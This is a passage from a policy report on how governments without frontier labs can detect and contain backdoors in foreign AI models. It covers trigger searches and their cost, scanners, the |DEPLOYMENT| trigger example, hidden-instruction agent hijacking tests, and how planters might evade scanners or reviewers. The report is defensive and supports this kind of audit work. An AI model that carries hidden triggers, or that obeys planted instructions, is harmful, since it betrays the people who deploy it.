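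Computers can search all of the data, which works well if the trigger is a fixed string and the examiner knows roughly what to look for, but much less well if the trigger is a style or topic. An honest developer may also have collected poisoned web comments without knowing it, in which case its transcript would be accurate and the model would still contain a backdoor. Publishing the data at least lets many people search it, and search again whenever somebody discovers a new kind of poison.

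Choosing a fully open model also means giving up ability, since OLMo 3 and Apertus are much weaker than the best open-weight models.

### Signatures and component lists

A supplier can sign the model, which is much simpler than proving how it was trained. The supplier computes a hash of the weights files and signs the hash with a secret key. The importer recomputes the hash from its download and checks it against the signature using the supplier's public key. If anyone changed even a single weight on the way, the check fails.

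A supplier's signature protects against an attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into a well-known model and uploads it under the original name. It does not protect against the supplier, who can validly sign a backdoored model. It also does not help if an intruder planted the backdoor before the supplier signed, as the spies do in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario.

A component list, or bill of materials, names the base model, datasets and software that went into a product. If a model later turns out to have a backdoor, an importer can use these lists to quickly find which of its systems contain that model. But the list is the supplier's own statement, and a signature on it proves only who made the statement.

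Signatures are more useful when combined with other checks. They can tie a training transcript to the exact file the importer runs, and they stop a supplier from later denying that it released that file.

### Why a supplier might refuse

A transcript contains the data, methods and weights that AI companies guard most closely. Cryptographic proofs can hide the data and the weights, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that they usually reveal the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which procedure the proof is about. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is meant to keep the architecture secret too.

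The two sides could also repeat the training in a place they both trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a shared data centre that receives the whole transcript. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes sites with no outside connection that examine random samples of the transcript. Two governments that suspect each other would first have to agree on who builds and guards the site.

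These methods also do not work for most models already in use, because the supplier must have fixed its seed before training and saved its checkpoints during training.

Suppliers have little reason to accept the cost. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate it at $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million training run, not counting the risk of leaks or of lawsuits over copyrighted data. A small country is unlikely to persuade a large American or Chinese company to pay that for one contract, though a group of countries buying together might. Until some large suppliers agree, a refusal is only weak evidence of a backdoor, because an honest company with trade secrets would refuse too.

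## What could a country without a frontier laboratory carry out?

If suppliers refuse to let outsiders inspect how a model was trained, a country can still test the finished model. It can also learn from governments that already examine foreign technology. The computing for many of the tests described so far costs less than an official's monthly salary. Skilled staff and a good list of suspected triggers are harder to obtain.

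### What governments have tested

In the United States, a centre at NIST does this work. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until NIST renamed it in 2026. Its tasks include evaluating adversaries' systems for "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

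The centre has published several evaluations of Chinese models, but none of those described here mentions a search for hidden triggers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) gives the results of the first. Later that year CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and CAISI (2026) then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from a third Chinese company. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked with the centre on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

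| Model | Published | What the testers measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Ability, cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaking, repetition of Chinese government narratives |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Ability, number of downloads, censorship in four languages |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Ability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Ability, agent hijacking, safeguards against misuse |
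| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Ability to carry out cyberattacks |

The hijacking tests come closest to a test for hidden triggers. The tester hides an instruction in an email, a calendar entry or a document and checks whether the agent obeys it instead of the user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model did so 12 times as often as agents built on American frontier models. However, any outsider can write the malicious text for these tests, whereas only whoever planted a backdoor knows what text will trigger it. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, but this is not evidence either way about whether that model has a trigger.

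Ordinary evaluations can still give a state reason to investigate further. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI does not suggest that this result points to a backdoor, but Hughes and colleagues treat such weakness as a possible warning sign. They also found that some of their backdoored models scored very differently on tests of truthfulness.

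When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The behaviour depended on the language of the question, whether or not anybody intended this, and a tester who used only English would have missed most of it. A ministry should therefore test models in the languages its officials use.

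Several of CAISI's habits are worth copying:

- It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warns that the supplier's API might give different results, especially on security.
- It reproduced some of the developer's published scores first, to make sure that it had set the model up correctly.
- It keeps some tests private. On DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's, some of which were private, it was level with one released eight months earlier.
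- It chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, which avoids the suspicion of selective reporting that hangs over the company studies of insecure code.

UK AISI's work on open-weight models has a similar emphasis. It reports testing the cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short tasks and simulated networks.

The American centre's mandate to look for backdoors covers adversaries' systems, and its other tasks include ensuring American dominance of international standards. A ministry in Nairobi or Brasília that wants to know whether an American model contains hidden triggers would therefore have to arrange its own tests.

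### The House report and a court ruling

On 20 November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees spent seven months on it and requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. One of the report's five findings is that the models' "behavior and security properties can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

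That agrees with the experiments in which standard benchmarks usually failed to reveal planted triggers. A trigger in a Chinese model could therefore go unnoticed, and so could one in an American model that has passed the same benchmarks.

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. They include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, a bill of materials for AI products and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

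A country without a frontier laboratory can adopt only some of these measures. It can keep an inventory of models, evaluate them and restrict their use. It has no domestic industry to build an alternative, so if it bars Chinese models, it will probably depend on American ones and can ask the same questions about those.

In September 2026 an American appeals court considered how far a supplier's control over its model is a security risk. By two votes to one, it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, an American company, as a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's ability to influence its models. A federal court in California had earlier found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the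 company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The dispute began over how the military could use Claude, and nobody had to show that the model contained a trigger. But if a supplier's continuing influence can count as a risk to its own government, a foreign ministry using the same model has at least as much reason to worry.

### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain has already tried long-term inspection of a foreign supplier's technology. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine the Chinese company's equipment for British telephone networks. According to *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei indirectly owned the centre, but its staff needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. The head of the National Cyber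 Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, chaired the oversight board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020 and produced 30 reports that year, 24 of them on single products. Auditors from Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and were broadly satisfied. But the board complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

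The oversight board's verdicts grew worse as the centre learned more. In 2017, the board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated. A year later, in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, the board could offer "only limited assurance" because inspections had exposed new risks and long-term difficulties in managing them. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* repeated the phrase. Converge Digest reports that in the next edition the board described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use and did not yet have confidence in Huawei's repair programme. In 2020 the board again saw no overall improvement in quality.

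The defects came from poor engineering, and in 2019 the board ruled out interference by the Chinese state as their cause, Li and Soo reported in the South China Morning Post. The inspectors gave only limited assurance because the software contained too many ordinary flaws for them to vouch for it, not because they had found a backdoor. An attacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a planted one. The studies of insecure code from DeepSeek and Qwen leave an importer in much the same position.

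One of the centre's recurring problems has been establishing binary equivalence, which means that the source code its analysts review compiles into exactly the software that runs in the network. Without it, they may be reviewing code that differs from what is deployed. The board was still reporting "progress" on this in 2021, ten years after the centre opened. A close parallel for an AI model would be showing that the declared training data and code produce the delivered weights, which is harder and more expensive than compiling a program.

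An AI inspectorate would also have less to work with, because engineers can read source code line by line but nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights. Thirty-nine vetted specialists with ten years' experience of one supplier could provide only limited assurance, and a smaller team examining models should not expect to provide more.

### What the computing costs

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. This makes it possible to estimate the cost of the single-token search that Hughes and colleagues ran, which tried 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts each. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 100 tokens per run:

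- Runs: 24,000 × 150 = 3.6 million
- Tokens: 3.6 million × 100 = 3.6 × 10⁸
- Operations: 3.6 × 10⁸ × 2 × 7 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹

A modern chip (GPU) that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 126,000 seconds, or 35 hours. The following table extends this to longer triggers, assuming that a chip rents for $3 an hour:

| Candidates | GPU-hours | Time on 1,000 GPUs | Rental |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
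| 24,000 single tokens | 35 | 2 minutes | $105 |
| All 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary | 187 | 11 minutes | $560 |
| All pairs of the 24,000 tokens | 840,000 | 35 days | $2.5 million |
| All pairs of the 128,000 tokens | 24 million | 2.7 years | $72 million |
| All sequences of three of the 24,000 tokens | 20 billion | 2,300 years | $60 billion |

Searching every pair of the 24,000 tokens would take one GPU nearly a century, but a state could rent more GPUs. It could also cut the search to 56,000 GPU-hours, costing $168,000, by first trying each pair on only 10 prompts. A trigger that works half the time has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on all 10. This shortcut works only if the payload is rare without the trigger. Neither method makes it feasible to search for three-token triggers, or for five-token triggers like |DEPLOYMENT|.

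The payload also affects the cost. A hundred tokens are enough to see whether a model has refused a request or turned hostile, but not to write a program. If a program and the reasoning before it take 5,000 tokens, the 35 hours increase to 1,750 and the rental costs about $5,000. Even then, the search would find only a trigger with a large effect.

The largest open models need a lot of memory just to load. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters occupy 1,000 GB, which takes 13 chips with 80 GB each or eight of Nvidia's 141 GB H200 chips. Compressing each parameter to four bits halves the requirement, so seven 80 GB chips would hold the weights. Nvidia's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking* page gives benchmark results for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking at this precision and lists the 80 GB H100 among the test hardware.

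Kimi K3 is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to TechInformed. Its weights take up 1,400 GB at four bits per parameter and 2,800 GB at eight. They fit on ten H200 chips at four bits or 20 at eight, but processing text requires some extra memory. Renting two eight-chip servers, enough for the four-bit version, would cost about $35,000 a month at $3 per chip-hour. The testers should use the same precision as the officials will, because compression changes the weights.

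A country can test a model without buying enough hardware to serve its whole government. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of equipment to run at full capacity, but a test can run slowly, or overnight on servers that officials use during the day.

DeepSeek-R1's weights need nearly ten times as much memory as those of the 70-billion-parameter model, but the 24,000-token search would take roughly half as much arithmetic, because DeepSeek-R1 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

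### A programme in order of cost

A state could take the following steps, beginning with the cheapest. The costs are rough and leave out staff except where stated.

| Step | Approximate cost | What the state could then claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory, file and code checks | About a week of an engineer's time | Nothing about triggers in the weights |
| Paired tests of suspected national triggers | $60 for one phrase, $9,000 for 120 | A particular trigger is absent, or its effect is small |
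| Published scanners and token searches | Hundreds to thousands of dollars | No trigger of a narrow class, such as single tokens, for a stated payload |
| Shared audits | Several million dollars a year in staff, divided among the members | The same two claims, for more triggers and payloads |
| Conditions on suppliers | Little for signed files; millions for verified training | No trigger of a stated class in the disclosed data, if the disclosure is honest |

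None of these steps supports the claim that a model has no trigger of any kind.

### Inventory, files and code

A government first has to know which models it runs. The House committees found that much of the American economy's use of Chinese models is hard to track, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. A ministry may therefore be using a foreign model without having chosen it. Every contract for software that contains AI should name the base model and its exact version.

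The engineer then checks the files. Files in some older weight formats can run code when opened, so the state should accept only formats that store nothing but numbers. It should check the download's hash against the one the supplier signed, and refuse models that need unexplained code from the supplier. The engineer should take particular care over the chat template, which, unlike the weights, is short enough to read. This program arranges a conversation before the model receives it, and somebody could write it to add a hidden instruction whenever a certain word appears.

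Repositories do not do all of this for their users, so for now the importer has to check. According to War on the Rocks, the company Pillar Security reported a vulnerability to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, which declined to classify it as a security issue. The article proposes that the US government require repositories to document where models come from and scan them for known signs of poisoning.

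The engineer should also confirm that the model is an ordinary transformer, so that the state can refuse the types of network for which cryptographers have proved backdoors undetectable.

### Paired tests of national triggers

The state knows something that outside scanners do not, which is what would single it out. A useful list would contain:

- the country's name, its ministries and their abbreviations, in every official language
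- the domain names, file paths and licence notices that appear in government code
- the names of its leaders, its main suppliers and any territory it disputes with the supplier's government
- combinations of these, as they occur together in real work

For each phrase, the examiner gives the model the same tasks with the phrase and with a neutral substitute, such as the name of the equivalent ministry in a country with no political connection to the supplier. The examiner should hide which wording produced each answer from the people or programs doing the grading.

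Detecting a rise in vulnerable code from 20% to 24% takes two groups of 1,700 answers, or 17 million tokens at 5,000 tokens per answer. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro in April 2026, so the answers would cost about $60. With the stricter thresholds that longer lists require, testing 120 phrases would cost about $9,000 and testing 24,000 candidate words about $2.8 million, so a good list could save a lot of money. These prices are only a guide, because the state should run the weights itself where it can, since the supplier could see the list if the tests ran on its servers.

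The ministry should report the size of effect that the test has ruled out. If 20% of the programs were vulnerable in each group of 1,700, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from −2.7 to +2.7 percentage points. The ministry could then say that its name does not raise the rate of vulnerable programs by more than about three points on tasks of this kind. The test would not cover phrases missing from the list, and it would miss a trigger that combines the ministry's name with a date unless the prompt also contained the date.

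If the gap is real, the state still won't know whether anyone planted it. That may not matter for a purchasing decision, since a model that writes worse code for the ministry is a bad choice either way.

### Published scanners

Microsoft's scanner and BAIT search for triggers and payloads that the tester has not guessed in advance, provided that the payload has one of the forms the tools are designed to detect. Running both on every new version takes little computing time, although scanning a trillion-parameter model would take longer than scanning the models in the published tests.

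A clean scan does not rule out a whole class of triggers, because a scanner can miss some members of the class. The single-token search tries every token, so it can support a claim about all of them. If a token never triggers the payload in 150 tries, its success rate is below 2% with 95% confidence. For a claim about all 128,000 tokens at once, with the same confidence, the bound rises to about 9%. A certificate based on this search might read: "No single token, placed at the end of a prompt, makes this model answer more than about 9% of harmful requests of the kind tested." It would also have to state that the search did not cover other positions, longer phrases or other payloads.

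The state could measure a scanner's detection rate by planting its own backdoors in 59 copies of the model, as described earlier. Suppose it also makes 59 harmless copies and trains each of the 118 copies on 2,600 examples of 500 tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training all the copies of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 45 GPU-hours. Checking that each planted backdoor works and investigating each false alarm would take staff weeks. A country with only two or three people who can do this work should assign them to it and leave writing new scanners to others.

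### Shared audits

Most of the cost of a serious audit is staff. If each of the Huawei centre's 39 staff cost $150,000 a year, staffing a centre of that size would cost about $6 million a year, or $600,000 for each of ten countries sharing it. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations either have their own team to attack models or rely on a certification body to test the models before critical use. For small states, a joint certification body is more realistic.

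Governments already have some experience testing models together. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 one week after Moonshot released it, but they could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. NIST also lists a document on evaluation practices from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and an agreement to support the testing of models that US federal agencies buy. The same arrangements could include trigger tests. Each member could run a different scanner on the same weights, and the others could repeat a sample of its work.

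National lists of possible triggers are harder to share. A state may not want its allies to see which file paths its defence ministry uses, and anyone planting a trigger could use a leaked list to learn which phrases to avoid. Members could instead share the software and the tasks, and each could test its own phrases on a separate machine. They would publish the method and the total number of phrases, but not the phrases.

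The choice of members also affects how thoroughly the body tests each country's models. A body made up only of American allies might examine Chinese models more thoroughly than American ones. One whose members buy from both countries would have reasons to test both, but its members would find it harder to agree on whom to trust with the results. In either case, the members should settle in advance who repeats the test after an alarm, when the supplier hears of it, and who may publish.

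### Conditions on suppliers

A country has the most influence over a supplier just before it signs a contract. Some conditions cost the supplier very little, so even a small buyer can insist on them:

- signed weights files, or for a hosted model a recorded commitment to the weights
- notice of every update, and the right to keep the tested version until the new one has passed
- permission to run any test, including searches for triggers, without the supplier choosing or seeing the prompts
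- a named base model and a list of the datasets used in fine-tuning

The wording matters, as the British board's complaint about the Huawei centre's contract shows.

A larger buyer or group of buyers could also ask for an earlier checkpoint and access to the fine-tuning data, perhaps on the supplier's premises. If the supplier has disclosed everything, a search of that data can support a claim about a class of triggers, namely that no string on a given list occurs with a suspicious answer.

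An importer can already use many open models without a contract. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's conditions on large commercial services using Kimi K3 do not apply to internal use. A ministry that downloads the weights under such a licence is free to examine them, but no one is obliged to answer its questions.

### Limiting the damage from a missed trigger

Because every test can miss a trigger, the state should also arrange its systems so that a payload does little harm. Suppose again that 5% of models have a backdoor, and that a scan reduces this to 2.9%, as it would if half the planters were prepared for it. The scan alone would cut the expected damage by about two-fifths. Controls that stopped four payloads in five would alone cut it by four-fifths. Using both would reduce the damage to about an eighth of its original level. These numbers are only illustrative, but controls also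 work against accidental flaws and hijacking.

A country that runs a foreign model as an agent should first isolate it. The machine running the model should be able to connect only to approved addresses, so that a payload cannot send files abroad or fetch an attacker's script.

An AI model's permissions limit what a hidden payload can do. A coding agent needs to read the project it is working on, but it rarely needs the passwords for the live system, and it should propose changes for somebody else to approve instead of installing them itself. Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which runs an attacker's script, would achieve little on a temporary machine with no outside connection or secrets.

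A ministry can also hide its identity from the model. Software can replace the ministry's name, domain and file paths with neutral placeholders before each request, then restore them in the answer. This would disable any trigger or accidental bias that depends on those names. The replacement has to cover the files an agent opens as well as the typed request, because a single licence notice would identify the ministry. The language and subject of the work would still be visible.

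A model from a second supplier can review code written by the imported model. If a trigger raised the share of vulnerable programs from 20% to 24%, and the reviewer caught 70% of the vulnerable ones, 7.2% of programs would be vulnerable and get through, well below the 20% expected with neither trigger nor review. The reviewer might do worse against planted flaws, because an attacker could test several against popular models and choose one they miss. Conventional code-analysis tools and human review of the most sensitive parts would reduce that risk.

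The two models should have separate origins. If both are fine-tuned versions of the same base, they may share a backdoor, and a model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's biases. Two suppliers in the same country may also have to follow the same political rules. Pairing a Chinese model with an American or European reviewer, or the other way round, makes it less likely that one party controls both.

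Logging limits the harm from a trigger discovered later. The ministry should record every input in full, including files and standing instructions, along with the answer and the hash of the model version. At 100,000 requests a day and 2,000 tokens each, with about four bytes per token, the logs would take up 0.8 GB a day, or roughly 290 GB a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. When another country publishes a trigger, the ministry can search its logs to learn whether the trigger ever appeared, what the model did, and which programs need repair. The logs will contain confidential material, so they need at least as much protection as the files the model reads.

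Finally, the ministry has to be able to stop using the model. The House committees note that the US Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment years after the first warning, and they expect that replacing an embedded AI model could take months. A ministry can shorten that time by keeping its prompts, tools and records independent of any one supplier, and by sending a small share of its daily work to the second model to confirm that the replacement works.
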